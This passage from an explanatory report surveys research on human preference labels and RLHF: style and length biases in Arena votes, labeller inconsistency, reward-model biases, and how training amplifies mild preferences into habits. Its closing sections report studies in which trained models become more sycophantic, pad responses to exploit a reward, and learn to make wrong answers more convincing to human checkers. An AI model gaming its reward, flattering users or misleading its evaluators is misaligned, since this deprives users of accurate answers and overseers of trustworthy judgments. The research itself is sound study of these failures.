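Even a weak preference can produce shifts of this size, because the leading models' ratings were so close. On the usual Elo scale, where a 400-point gap means odds of ten to one, Arena's length coefficient of 0.249 equals about 43 points. The seven highest-rated models on Scale AI's leaderboard were within 53 points of one another.

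Users tended to favour the response that took longer to load, even after the adjustment for length. Scale AI suggests that people may take a longer wait as a sign of deeper thought, but acknowledges that an unmeasured factor could explain the pattern.

Claude Opus 4.1 with extended thinking fell from second to seventh when Scale AI controlled for loading time. However, the slower responses may have been better. Thinking causes the delay, so an adjustment that removes the advantage of slow responses may also remove some of the benefit of thinking. Scale AI found that extended thinking helped on difficult prompts and made little difference on easy ones. Similarly, if good explanations need more words, the length adjustment may remove some of the benefit of explaining well.

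### Cheerful responses and emojis

Arena later added the number of emojis and the emotional tone of the response to its regression. Gemini 2.0 Flash sorted the tone into five categories from very negative to very positive, following instructions to ignore the user's messages. After the adjustment, Grok-3 and an experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick fell, and Claude 3.7, which has a more neutral style, rose.

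Very positive responses beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Neutral responses lost to every other tone except negative. Arena interprets this as a sign that people generally like emotional expression, but these raw win rates are not adjusted for which model wrote the response. A strong model that tends to write cheerfully could raise the win rate of positive responses even if voters chose its responses for other reasons.

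Very negative responses beat neutral ones 54% of the time and mildly negative ones 65% of the time. Arena thinks this is because users jokingly ask the model to insult them, in which case a polite reply fails the task. The classifier ignored the user's messages, so it couldn't distinguish requested insults from unprompted rudeness.

### How Arena treats style now

Style control is still part of Arena's method. Arena's *FAQ* lists the ease of adding style terms as one reason for using the Bradley–Terry model. Arena publishes its text, vision, search and document leaderboards both with and without style control, so readers can see how much difference it makes.

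The adjustment doesn't carry over to every kind of response. According to Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog*, in August 2025 the company noticed that style affected votes differently for models that search the web. It made the plain Bradley–Terry ranking the default on the leaderboard for those models while it studied the difference. The entry doesn't explain how the effects differed.

In May 2026, Arena used the same technique to correct two other distortions. It had been turning 10% of ordinary conversations with a single model into comparisons between two randomly chosen models. In these comparisons, unlike in PreferRead, voters favoured the response on the left. They also favoured models from the same organisation as the model that had written the earlier part of the conversation. Arena added a term for each distortion to the regression, so that the effects of position and familiarity would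 not be counted as model strength.

### Seven patterns in human and AI labels

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, looked for seven patterns in human votes from Arena and in labels made by GPT-4. They concluded that people and GPT-4 both favour length, bold type, lists, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone, usually GPT-4 more strongly, and that only GPT-4 favours emojis and links.

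Two sets of labels came from GPT-4. One was from AlpacaEval, a test in which GPT-4 compares a model's responses with reference responses that GPT-4 itself wrote. The other was UltraFeedback, in which GPT-4 rates each quality separately. The table gives the average length of chosen and rejected responses and, for three of the patterns, the share of each group that contained it.

| | People, Arena: chosen / rejected | GPT-4, AlpacaEval: chosen / rejected | GPT-4, UltraFeedback: chosen / rejected |
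|---|---|---|---|
| Length in words | 192 / 160 | 325 / 239 | 198 / 175 |
| Exclamation marks | 18.5% / 15.8% | 23.3% / 21.8% | 22.5% / 24.0% |
| Affirmative tone | 7.3% / 6.5% | 10.1% / 9.1% | 10.9% / 11.7% |
| Links | 1.2% / 1.1% | 1.6% / 1.3% | 3.2% / 2.3% |

The responses people chose were 20% longer than the ones they rejected. For GPT-4, the difference was 36% in AlpacaEval and 13% in UltraFeedback. Exclamation marks are an exception to the claim that GPT-4's preferences are usually stronger, since the gap between chosen and rejected responses was larger for people. In UltraFeedback, exclamation marks and an affirmative tone were slightly more common in the responses GPT-4 rejected.

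These percentages also imply rough win rates. If exclamation marks never appeared in both responses of a pair, the response with them won 54% of the human votes. On the same assumption, the response with an affirmative tone won 53%. Any overlap would push these rates further from 50%, but the preferences are probably still modest, in line with Arena's regression. Like any raw win rate, these figures don't separate the effect of the pattern from the quality of the responses that contain it.

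### Links are not quite citations

For links, the same estimate is 53% among human voters, close to the figure for an affirmative tone. Only about 1,100 of the responses in the human data had a link, so the margin of error is around three percentage points and an even split is possible. That is too few responses to show whether people favour links. For GPT-4, the estimate is 54% in AlpacaEval and 58% in UltraFeedback, both from larger numbers of links.

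The presence of a link is also only a partial measure of citation. Zhang and colleagues recorded whether a response had a link, not how many it had or whether the linked page supported the claim. Anthropic's labellers often preferred responses with broken links, which suggests that some people give credit for a source without opening it. To measure that tendency, researchers would have to vary the number of citations and their accuracy separately.

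Models that search the web are the natural place to try this, because they cite sources routinely and the number of citations would vary enough to use in a regression. This may be one reason Arena found that style has a different effect for these models, though Arena doesn't say so.

### What happens when only the format changes?

To separate format from content, Zhang and colleagues took responses that contained a pattern and removed it without changing the rest. They made 200 pairs of original and edited responses for each of six patterns (all except length) and had GPT-4 Turbo and six open models choose between the two versions. A model with no preference for the pattern should pick each version about half the time.

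GPT-4 Turbo chose the version with bold type 89.5% of the time, the one with links 87% and the one with lists 76%. In the first section's formula, 89.5% corresponds to b = 2.1, about ten times the mild taste in that section's example. The open models varied widely. One reward model, ArmoRM, chose bold type 98% of the time, lists 50.5% (about chance) and links only 27%. Another, OffsetBias, chose lists 84% of the time, a stronger preference than it had before extra training to remove several other biases.

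Removing some kinds of formatting also removes content. A response without its links has lost its sources, so a judge could reasonably prefer the original. This reason is weaker for bold type, and even weaker for an exclamation mark.

Zhang and colleagues didn't show these edited pairs to people, so there is no human figure to compare with the 89.5%. The closest evidence is the markdown test in *Judging the Judges*, which suggests that people favor formatting much less than AI judges do, but its 30 pairs are too few to measure how weak the human preference is.

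### A hundred pairs can teach a preference for lists

A reward model may learn to favor a format from relatively few labels. Zhang and colleagues removed every example containing the pattern they were studying from a filtered version of UltraFeedback. They then added a small number of pairs in which the chosen response had the pattern and the rejected one was the same text without it. The table shows how often the resulting reward models gave the higher score to the response with bold type or a list in new pairs.

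| Added pairs, as a share of the data | Chooses bold | Chooses list |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51.0% |
| 0.14% | 61.0% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66.0% | 74.0% |
| 0.70% | 88.0% | 77.5% |
| 1.40% | – | 79.5% |

If the percentages refer to the roughly 71,600 pairs left after filtering by score, 0.14% is about 100 pairs. That was enough to turn indifference to lists into a clear preference for them. The preference for bold type developed more slowly, then rose sharply between 250 and 500 pairs.

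The design makes the effect as strong as it can be. The researchers had deleted every other example with a list, so nothing in the data contradicted the added pairs. Format was the only difference within those pairs, so the reward model could learn nothing else from them. In an ordinary dataset, lists appear in both preferred and rejected responses, good and bad, and many more examples would counteract 100 biased labels.

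The experiment is therefore most relevant to features that are rare in the training data. Bold type appeared in fewer than 2% of responses in the datasets that Zhang and colleagues analysed, and lists were about 20 times more common. For a rare feature, a few hundred labels from one group of labellers, or collected under one set of instructions that encouraged good formatting, could account for most of what the reward model learns about it.

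### Why the datasets disagree

People favoured longer responses on Arena and in Scale AI's app, but the strength of that preference, and people's preferences for other features, vary between datasets. As with agreement, this may partly depend on who does the labelling, since Arena's voters and Scale AI's users mostly judge replies to their own requests and paid labellers usually don't. Scale AI's users are also an unusual group. Their median age is 31, and 89% have a college degree. Neither company published effects for comparable groups of people, so it's hard to say how much it matters who the labellers are.

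The question annotators are asked also matters. GPT-4 made the labels in both AlpacaEval and UltraFeedback, but its preference for length was much weaker in UltraFeedback. Zhang and colleagues suggest that format has less influence when annotators score truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness separately than when they choose the better response overall. That's plausible, and it fits ArmoRM's lack of preference for lists, since that model also scores several qualities separately. But ArmoRM had one of the strongest preferences for bold type, so separate scoring doesn't reliably prevent format from influencing the choice.

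The comparison between the two GPT-4 datasets isn't a clean test either, because UltraFeedback compares responses from four models per prompt, while AlpacaEval compares 258 models with GPT-4. Annotation instructions can also address length directly. Under NVIDIA's rule that the shorter of two equal responses should win, the preference for longer responses on Arena would count as an error.

The mix of models that wrote the responses limits what any regression can find, because headings and bullet points can't decide many votes if nearly every response has them. In 2024, a model could stand out by using markdown, but by the time of Scale AI's leaderboard, o3 and o4-mini stood out because they didn't use it. Voters' tastes may have been the same in both years, but the votes came from different models and different kinds of prompt.

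The length coefficient also depends on which models are compared, because its unit is the typical difference in length between their responses. Suppose voters have the same taste for length in every pool of models, worth 0.25 in the formula when one response is twice as long as the other. If that is a typical difference in the pool, the coefficient is 0.25. If the typical difference is half as large, the coefficient is about 0.125, and voters appear to care half as much about length. Published coefficients are comparable only after converting them to the same difference in length, such as 400 words against 200. That conversion requires the standard deviation, which LMSYS's post doesn't give.

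## When is a liking for style a distortion, and when is it a real preference?

Suppose a driver with a flat battery asks a chat model how to jump-start a car. One response gives six numbered steps, the other gives the same instructions in a paragraph, and a labeller chooses the list. A regression can estimate how often labellers choose lists, but it can't determine whether this labeller was right to choose one.

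When a labeller chooses a response with numbered steps, the steps may be easier to follow, in which case a model should learn that preference. Or the labeller may have preferred the list even though it helped no one and perhaps hid a mistake. The labeller may also have had no preference and picked the list because it was the most noticeable difference between the responses.

### The case for trusting the reader

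A driver jump-starting a car has to keep looking back at the instructions, and numbered steps make it easier to find the right place. Order, clarity and completeness are part of what makes an answer good. Developers also have no better authority on readability than readers.

Readers seem to be fairly selective about features meant to please them, and don't automatically prefer a text that has them. In *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026), people compared scientific texts with versions that a language model had tried to improve. They favoured the model's versions most strongly for clarity and excitement, but still preferred the human original in a substantial share of cases. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), people compared two responses to their own past ChatGPT queries, only one of which used stored details about them. When researchers told the model to use those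 details wherever possible, people preferred the personalised response 34.6% of the time and the ordinary one 49.3%.

People may also reasonably want something other than the best result. *Human-AI Collaboration* (2025) found that an AI partner's performance did not significantly affect which partner people preferred. They preferred partners that took account of their intentions and left them a meaningful part in the task. That isn't a mistake if they wanted to take part.

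### The case for calling it a distortion

The labeller's own car starts perfectly well. They aren't going to follow the instructions, so a mistake costs them nothing.

Suppose the last step in the list is to attach the final black clamp to the dead battery. The usual advice is to attach it to bare metal away from the battery, because a spark near the battery could ignite gas. A labeller who prefers this list to a correct paragraph would presumably change their mind if they learned about this risk.

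The list could have won because the labeller likes lists, which is the pull b in the Bradley–Terry formula. It could also have made the mistake harder to notice, and that would affect even someone with no taste for lists. Say the mistake costs a response one point when the labeller notices it and nothing otherwise. If labellers notice it 60% of the time, they choose the wrong answer over an otherwise equal one 36% of the time. If the list lowers the chance of noticing to 40%, the wrong answer's share rises to 41%, even with b at zero. (These numbers are for illustration.)

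A feature can distort labels without hiding anything. For example, a model may break a one-sentence answer into bullets and win votes although nobody finds the bullets easier to read. But it is hard to decide what counts as a benefit. *Judging the Judges* defines an AI judge's bias as "a systematic preference that human readers do not share". That definition works for comparing AI judges with people, but it excludes any bias that people share. If every labeller missed the wrong clamp, their preference for the list would count as unbiased. A better criterion is whether labellers would keep their choice after learning what they had missed.

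### The case that there was no preference to record

Both of these arguments assume that the labeller prefers one response. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position: RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, argue that this is often untrue, especially for questions about values. They draw on decades of research into surveys and decisions. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that many people's answers to the same political question at different times were only weakly related. Later experiments found that people react differently to a "90% survival rate" and a "10% mortality rate", though the two mean the same thing.

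A labeller who has never thought about how to present jump-starting instructions might pick the list on Monday because it looks organised, and the paragraph on Thursday because it seems friendlier. Ghafouri and colleagues sort labellers' answers into four kinds:

| Kind of answer | What the labeller does | Typical sign | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | Answers because the task requires it, without having a preference | Scores for the same item vary widely for no plausible reason | Exclude it or give it less weight |
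| Constructed preference | Forms a view on the spot from whatever stands out | Equivalent items get different scores | Improve the question and interpret with caution |
| Measurement artefact | Misunderstands the task or doesn't read properly | An obvious failure gets a high score | Fix the task or screen labellers |
| Genuine preference | Expresses a real view, which may not be firm | Answers stay similar over time and across wordings | Train on it and preserve real disagreement |

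They expect people to have stable preferences when one response is clearly better, and they don't claim that most labels are worthless. They also accept that someone who picks the same response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference worth learning. But they worry that ordinary training treats that person like someone with no preference, or someone whose choice depends on which response came first.

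### What the consistency tests found

Ghafouri and colleagues first looked at PRISM, a dataset in which people scored chat responses. They found 44 cases in which someone gave scores at least 15 points apart to the same response, from the same model, to the same prompt. One person scored the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. The researchers classified 25 of the cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as artefacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

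Those proportions describe only cases selected for being inconsistent. They also depend on the researchers' view of what someone could plausibly have a preference about. They thought nobody could have a preference about greetings and thanks, so they classified all 18 such cases as non-attitudes.

They also report that a typical PRISM labeller gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of the similar pairs they rated. This figure overstates how inconsistent labellers were, because the prompts in a pair were similar but the responses could differ. Of 135 inconsistent pairs with identical prompts, only 65 had practically identical responses. In the rest, labellers may have had good reason to give different scores.

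The second test used data from *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), in which 100 people rated the same 150 prompts for harm on a scale from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that they considered the same request in different words. A labeller's two scores for a pair were within 15 points of each other 70.8% of the time, but more than 30 points apart 16.7% of the time. One person gave 100 to a request for steps to override a reactor's boron controls while ignoring alarms, and 0 to a request for a plan to manipulate boron levels while suppressing automatic shutdown.

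The average scores for those two prompts also differed, by 14.9 points. The wording may have caused this, as the researchers believe, or labellers may have seen a real difference between the requests. A single researcher decided which pairs were equivalent.

Both tests use scores for single items, and PluriHarms concerns harmful prompts, not responses. Someone whose scores drift up by 20 points may still choose the same response from every pair. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* includes a small test of choices between responses, in which ten people judged 75 pairs again after three days. They preferred the same response 68.0% of the time. The rate was 73.9% when they had first called their choice "much better" and 58.6% when they had called it "slightly better", though the latter is based on only 29 choices.

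It's hard to say what 68% means. If everyone picks their usual favourite 80% of the time, two answers will match 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). But the figure would be the same if 36% of choices were completely settled and the other 64% were coin flips. Many weak preferences and a mixture of firm preferences and guesses therefore look alike when researchers ask only twice. (Labellers could also call a tie, which this calculation ignores.)

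Pooling many people's labels can still give a stable result. *LLMAdBench* (2026), which studies advertising in chat responses, repeatedly split its labels into random halves and found a reliability of about 0.97 for overall preferences, so new labels from similar people would probably give a similar result. High reliability, like high agreement between labellers, doesn't rule out a shared bias.

### Three meanings of "helpful"

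Labellers can also each be consistent while applying different criteria. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one person may read as informative, another as emotionally supportive and a third as actionable. For the flat battery, the first labeller might prefer a response that explains why the last clamp goes on bare metal. The second might choose whichever response reassures a stranded driver, and the third would probably want the numbered steps.

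Asking the labellers again wouldn't reveal the problem, because each would give the same answer, but interviewing them about how they understood the word might. Ghafouri and colleagues don't measure how often labellers understand it differently. If labellers want different things, a model could adapt to different users, but if they only read the instructions differently, the developer should rewrite the instructions.

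### Did removing inconsistent labellers change the verdicts?

The paper claims that filtering out inconsistent labellers flips the majority harm classification for 18.6% of PluriHarms prompts and shifts the mean rating by 13.2 points, but the appendix implies smaller effects.

Ghafouri and colleagues repeatedly drew five labellers for each prompt and classified it as harmful or not by majority vote, with 50 as the dividing line. Drawing only from the more consistent half of the labellers flipped 17 of the 150 classifications (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half flipped 11. Together these make 18.7%, which may be where the headline figure comes from, but a developer who removed the less consistent half would see only the 11.3% change.

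The more consistent half rated prompts as more harmful than the less consistent half did, by an average of 13.2 points. Removing the less consistent half would raise the overall average by about half that, or 6.6 points.

There is a larger problem with how they measured inconsistency here. Nobody rated the same prompt twice. The researchers grouped the prompts into themes, such as self-harm, and calculated:

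inconsistency = variance of a labeller's ratings within a theme / variance expected in random groups of that labeller's ratings

Ghafouri and colleagues found that less consistent labellers gave lower harm ratings on average (a correlation of −0.65), but this could come partly from how inconsistency is calculated. Suppose a strict labeller rates nine of ten prompts about self-harm 100 and the other 0, and gives 100 to 60% of all prompts in the dataset. A lenient labeller rates five of the ten 100 and five 0, and gives 100 to 20% of all prompts. The strict labeller's inconsistency is about 0.4 and the lenient one's is about 1.6, although both might give exactly the same ratings if asked again. The lenient labeller may be distinguishing dangerous requests from those of a worried parent.

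### Filtering can remove a sincere minority

If lenient labellers score as less consistent, filtering on that score will remove many of them, including people whose leniency is a considered view. Li and colleagues treat disagreement between labellers as information. In their data, labellers who were more educated, male or liberal tended to give lower harm ratings, while those with more experience of online toxicity gave higher ones. Personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation, though, and Ghafouri and colleagues found that such traits barely predicted inconsistency. A filter might therefore leave the mix of ages and backgrounds much the same while changing the mix of opinions.

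Filtering on repeated questions is fairer, but it can also suppress a minority whose preference is weak. Suppose 70% of labellers prefer lists and choose them 90% of the time, while 30% prefer prose just as sincerely but choose it only 65% of the time. A developer shows each labeller five pairs twice and keeps those who repeat their answer on at least four. About 78% of the labellers who prefer lists pass, but only 25% of those who prefer prose, so the share who prefer prose falls from 30% to 12%.

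A developer could compare the opinions of the labellers who passed with those of the labellers it removed, and give inconsistent answers less weight instead of deleting them. Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has yet shown whether filtering or weighting on these measures produces better reward models.

### Why labellers disagree

Disagreement can look like noise even when everyone has a clear preference. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Diverging Preferences*, looked for pairs on which labellers preferred different responses, leaving out those where all the preferences were slight or tied. These made up 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% in NVIDIA's HelpSteer2, where the researchers inferred preferences from separate ratings of each response. They then read samples of these pairs and recorded the apparent causes:

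| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length or level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Prompt open to more than one reading | 20% | 22% |
| Taste, as in creative writing | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical level | 10% | 10% |

People could disagree about a pair of responses for several reasons, and the remaining reasons mostly concerned refusals. In one example, where the disagreement is easy to understand, a user asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, and the other says in 53 words that it depends on the person.

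The researchers conclude that most disagreement comes from individual tastes, not labelling errors. That fits the first argument, that style preferences are real, though people want different styles. Even if people prefer longer responses on average, many may prefer shorter ones.

But the researchers inferred these causes from the responses without asking the labellers to judge the pairs again. Length may have been the most obvious difference between two responses but not the reason for anyone's choice. People choosing on a whim would also disagree most often about pairs with no clear winner. The table is good evidence of where labellers disagree, but weaker evidence that stable tastes explain the disagreement.

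Zhang and colleagues also found that ordinary reward models scored one response above the other by almost as wide a margin when labellers disagreed as when they agreed. The size of this margin was slightly worse than chance at identifying the pairs on which labellers disagreed. Reward models that predicted a range of scores for each response did better, because they could represent disagreement as well as an average.

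### Which test could tell the cases apart?

Five kinds of test bear on the labeller's choice of the jump-starting list, and each relies on a different assumption.

| Test | What it can show | What it assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Regression on style | Responses with lists win more votes | Quality doesn't rise along with the use of lists |
| Rewriting only the style | The format changed the choice | The content stays the same |
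| Comparison with checked facts | The labeller chose a response with a wrong step | The checker is right, and accuracy should decide the choice |
| Re-asking after more time | The choice survives a second look | The labeller has forgotten the first answer and uses the time to think or check |
| Task success | The instructions worked | The response caused the result, and the result captures what matters |

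A regression can attribute the effect of quality to style when good writing and good formatting go together. Suppose voters don't care about lists. Model X writes a careful step-by-step procedure in 80% of its responses and Model Y in 30%, and these procedures always come as lists. If care adds 0.5 to a response's Bradley–Terry score, X beats Y about 56% of the time. A regression that includes lists will attribute the whole 0.5 to them and estimate that the models are equally strong, which removes a lead X deserved. The votes would look the same if the responses were equally good and voters had an irrational liking for lists worth 0.5.

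Evidence other than the votes could help decide between the two explanations. *What Wins a Vote?* (Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent, 2026) analysed about 137,000 French-language votes from Compar:IA, a comparison site run by the French government. Adjusting for formatting, length and language moved 36 of the 116 models at least ten places in the ranking. But comparisons with external benchmarks didn't show that the adjusted ranking measured capability any better. The paper recommends publishing both the adjusted and unadjusted rankings.

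Rewriting the list as a paragraph avoids this problem because both versions contain the same instructions. If labellers still choose the list, the format explains their choice, though perhaps because numbered steps are easier to follow. To test whether the list also makes mistakes harder to see, researchers could name the wrong clamp in half the lists and half the paragraphs, then compare how often labellers notice the error in each format.

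Fact-checking gives the clearest evidence of distortion when it shows that a labeller chose the wrong answer, as expert checks did for assertive text. It doesn't show which of two accurate responses is better, though giving labellers more time could help with that. If a labeller first chooses a list, then switches to the correct paragraph after looking up the facts, the first choice was a mistake. A labeller who keeps choosing the list may really prefer it, or may never have checked.

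Task success comes closest to what users care about, and their ratings are a poor substitute for it. *Large-Scale User Behavior Analysis in Multimodal AI-Assisted Manual Task Execution* (2026) studied conversations with an assistant for recipes and DIY. Users' ratings had a correlation of only 0.24 with starting and completing the task. Three outside annotators who read the conversations agreed well with one another (0.70) but much less with the users (0.24), even though they were asked to rate from the user's perspective. This suggests that agreement among paid labellers is not reliable evidence of what users want.

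Feeling successful isn't a reliable guide either. In the game experiments of *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), the people who felt least successful with an AI assistant did best after losing access to it. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) randomly assigns people to assistants with different levels of sycophancy and records both their opinion of the assistant and how well they do the task. Researchers could adapt this design by varying formatting instead.

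Measuring outcomes can still miss the problem, depending on what researchers count as success. A list of jump-starting instructions that puts the last clamp on the dead battery is dangerous, but the car will usually start anyway, so the list would probably pass if researchers checked only whether the car started.

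## What happens to these tendencies when a model is trained on the labels?

A labeller with the mild taste for lists from the first section (b = 0.2) chooses the response with a list 55% of the time when two responses are equally good. A chat model trained on such choices may write lists much more often than that. Training rewards the model for high scores, not for matching how often people choose a list, and a list adds a little to the score every time.

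### How a 55% preference can become a 93% habit

The RLHF objective from the first section, in which β sets the penalty for moving away from the starting model, has a simple best solution:

π(y) ∝ π₀(y) · exp(r(y) / β)

π₀(y) is the probability that the starting model writes response y, π(y) is the probability after training, and r(y) is the score. The symbol ∝ means "in proportion to".

To see where this comes from, imagine moving a tiny amount of probability from response B to response A. The average score changes in proportion to r(A) − r(B). The penalty changes in proportion to β times the difference between log(π(A)/π₀(A)) and log(π(B)/π₀(B)). At the optimum these two changes are equal, because otherwise moving more probability one way or the other would still help. Rearranging gives:

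π(A) / π(B) = (π₀(A) / π₀(B)) · exp((r(A) − r(B)) / β)

If responses A and B are equally good but A has a feature that adds b to its score, training multiplies the odds of A over B by exp(b/β). If the feature is unrelated to everything else that affects the score, training multiplies the odds that a response has the feature by the same factor.

Suppose the starting model uses a list in 20% of its responses, which is odds of 0.25. With b = 0.2 and β = 0.05, the factor is exp(4), or about 55. The odds rise to 13.6, so the trained model uses a list about 93% of the time. The result depends heavily on β:

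| β | Odds multiplied by | Responses with a list |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.2 | 23% |
| 0.2 | 2.7 | 40% |
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 65% |
| 0.05 | 55 | 93% |
| 0.02 | 22,000 | over 99.9% |

At β = 1, training shifts the model's odds exactly as much as the taste shifts the labeller's (55 to 45 is about 1.2 to 1). At any smaller β, training shifts the model's odds more than the taste shifts the labeller's.

The calculation assumes that the reward model has learned a bonus of exactly 0.2 and that training reaches the optimum, which it may not. The values of β are illustrative and are meaningful only relative to the scale of the scores, since doubling every score has the same effect as halving β. Lists may also be related to quality. If a list reduces the quality of a response by 0.2 on a given prompt, that reduction cancels the bonus and lists stay at 20%.

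Under the formula, training amplifies real quality as well as style. But a model can add a list to almost any response, even if it can't make the response more accurate.

Annotation conditions affect the trained model by changing b. In the drift-diffusion example, b for a confident opening was about 0.7 for the careful labeller and 1.2 for the hasty one. With a penalty of β = 0.5, a confident opening that appears in 20% of responses before training appears in 50% after training on the careful labels and 73% after training on the hasty ones. With β = 0.05, it appears in more than 99.9% of responses after training on either set. So if the penalty is weak enough, giving labellers more time helps only if it brings b close to zero.

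Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk derive the same factor for labels made under strain. At β = 0.05, the bonus of 0.12 from their invented example would multiply the favoured response's odds by 11. They note that this describes an ideal optimum, and that finding the size of the effect in a real system would require measurement.

### Reward models can favour what people don't

The calculation also assumes that the reward model reproduces the labellers' preferences accurately. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* suggests that a reward model can favour features that people are indifferent to or dislike. The paper covers length, structure (such as lists), jargon, sycophancy and vagueness.

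To isolate each feature, the researchers had GPT-4o rewrite a response to exaggerate that feature. For example, a plain sentence about exercise and blood pressure became one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Rewriting can also change a text in unintended ways, so they had GPT-4o turn the exaggerated version back into a plain one and paired those two, which meant both texts had been rewritten. People then judged 100 pairs for each feature, and the researchers compared the majority choices with those of four open reward models.

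Across the five features, the correlation between having more of a feature and being preferred averaged +0.36 for a reward model and −0.12 for people, who slightly disliked the exaggerated versions. Reward models disagreed with the human majority on more than half the pairs for jargon and vagueness, but on only about 15% for structure, which people also liked.

All four reward models had been trained on the Skywork data, so the researchers looked for the source of these preferences in 2,500 of its pairs. When only one response had a list or similar structure, that response was labelled the better one 65.5% of the time. For jargon the figure was 54.4%, a preference about as mild as in the 55% example.

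A reward model could turn a mild preference for jargon in the labels into a stronger one in at least two ways. If jargon is more common in expert answers, the model could learn to treat it as a sign of expertise. If labellers like a few technical terms, the model may also learn that more is better, and give a high score to a sentence so full of them that no labeller would choose it. The paper doesn't test either explanation.

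Disagreement with the majority is also an imperfect measure of bias. For sycophancy, reward models and people chose the flattering version at similar overall rates, but they disagreed on about 40% of individual pairs. If people's votes on those pairs were nearly random, even an unbiased reward model would often disagree with them. The paper's formula also counts a tie as a vote against the exaggerated version.

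The researchers then tried to remove the preferences by training the reward models further. They took Skywork pairs in which neither response had the feature, used GPT-4o to add it to the rejected response, and left the preference label unchanged. They also mixed in some ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena. Average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and scores on RewardBench barely changed.

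Most of the gain came from vagueness and jargon, where disagreement fell by 22.8 and 17.1 percentage points. For length it fell by only 3.4 points, and it rose for structure (from 12.6% to 17.3%) and sycophancy (from 40.6% to 44.4%). The reward models had favored structure about as much as people did and flattery slightly less, so training them against both moved them away from human preferences. The experiment still shows that a reward model's preferences depend on the pairs it is trained on, as does the case of another reward model that came to prefer lists after a hundred or so pairs were added to its training data.

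### When does training make a model more agreeable?

When a user's prompt contains a false belief, labellers' preference for agreement conflicts with their preference for true answers. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) work out which preference is stronger.

They divide the possible responses into those that agree with the belief and those that correct it. Let p be the share of the starting model's responses that agree. Let m₁ be the average of exp(r/β) among the agreeing responses and m₀ the average among the correcting ones. With the penalty written as before, training changes the share by:

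change = p(1 − p)(m₁ − m₀) / (p·m₁ + (1 − p)·m₀)

The model becomes more sycophantic on that prompt if m₁ is greater than m₀. If p = 0.2 and m₁ is about 55 times m₀, the formula gives the same rise from 20% to 93% as the example with lists.

Because the exponential gives more weight to high scores, a few high-scoring agreeing responses can outweigh many low-scoring ones. Suppose every correction scores 0.1, while nine in ten agreeing responses score 0 and the tenth scores 0.3, for an average of 0.03. If 20% of responses agree before training, training with β = 1 lowers that share to 19%, while training with β = 0.05 and the same reward model raises it to 58%.

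When the penalty is strong, the average scores determine the direction, and Shapira and colleagues trace these scores back to the labels. For each pair of one agreeing and one correcting response, they take the log-odds that labellers choose the agreeing one, then average over all such pairs. If the Bradley–Terry model fits the labels, a positive average means that agreeing responses score higher on average.

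Labellers can prefer agreement in most comparisons even when the average log-odds favour correction. Suppose an agreeing response wins 60% of the votes against each of nine corrections but only 2% against a tenth, which is exceptionally clear. It wins 54% of the votes overall, but its average log-odds of winning are slightly negative because the one large loss outweighs the nine narrow wins. A modest number of excellent corrections in the data could therefore do a lot to limit sycophancy.

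Shapira and colleagues also argue that training has almost no effect if the starting model is so confident in the facts that it hardly ever agrees with a false belief. This is right for moderate training, but training still multiplies the odds of a sycophantic response, and a factor of 55 raises the rate from one in a thousand to about one in twenty.

They then measured how real reward models score agreement. They took factual questions and added a user's mistaken view, such as "I think the answer is X but I'm really not sure". In another version, the user challenged the model's first answer. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that endorsed the mistake and 64 that corrected it, and scored them with public reward models. The corrections had the higher average score on most prompts, but the agreeing responses scored higher on roughly 30% to 40%.

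To test whether these scores predict behaviour, the researchers used best-of-N selection, in which a model writes N responses and a reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This favours rewarded features much as training does. If the reward model favours lists, and ten otherwise equally good responses each have a 20% chance of containing one, the selected response will contain a list 89% of the time. As N grew, the selected responses became more sycophantic on prompts where the reward model had favoured agreement and less sycophantic on the others. A model trained by RLHF was also more sycophantic overall than its counterpart without that training.

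The best-of-N result is close to what one would expect, since the same reward model defined the two groups of prompts and selected the responses. It isn't trivial, because a different model wrote the responses used to sort the prompts. But the experiment starts with finished reward models and doesn't examine the labels they were trained on, so it can't show whether a reward model favours a wrong answer because its labellers liked agreement or because it can't identify the right one.

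Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but don't test, that the problem is worse when the person who wrote the prompt also judges the responses, because people may favour answers that match their own beliefs. The difference between paid labellers and Arena's voters on invalid claims about morals and relationships is consistent with this conjecture, though those datasets differ in other respects.

### Training can make wrong answers more convincing

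Researchers have also compared chat models before and after training. *A Long Way to Go* (Singhal and colleagues, 2023) studied length, using a reward model built from votes on the Stack Exchange question-and-answer sites. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) reports that the model trained with it exploited the reward by writing long, lower-quality responses. Hosking and colleagues (2023) found early signs that training on human feedback makes models more assertive.

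A developer can notice padding by reading a few responses. Wen and colleagues were more concerned about changes that fool the person checking, so they tested whether people could still tell a model's right answers from its wrong ones after it was trained.

In the question-answering task, a model read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators recruited through Upwork, a freelancing site, could see the passage and had three minutes to decide which answer was correct. In the programming task, ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct, and could write and run their own tests. Each task used 250 questions, and evaluators didn't know whether a response came from the model before or after training.

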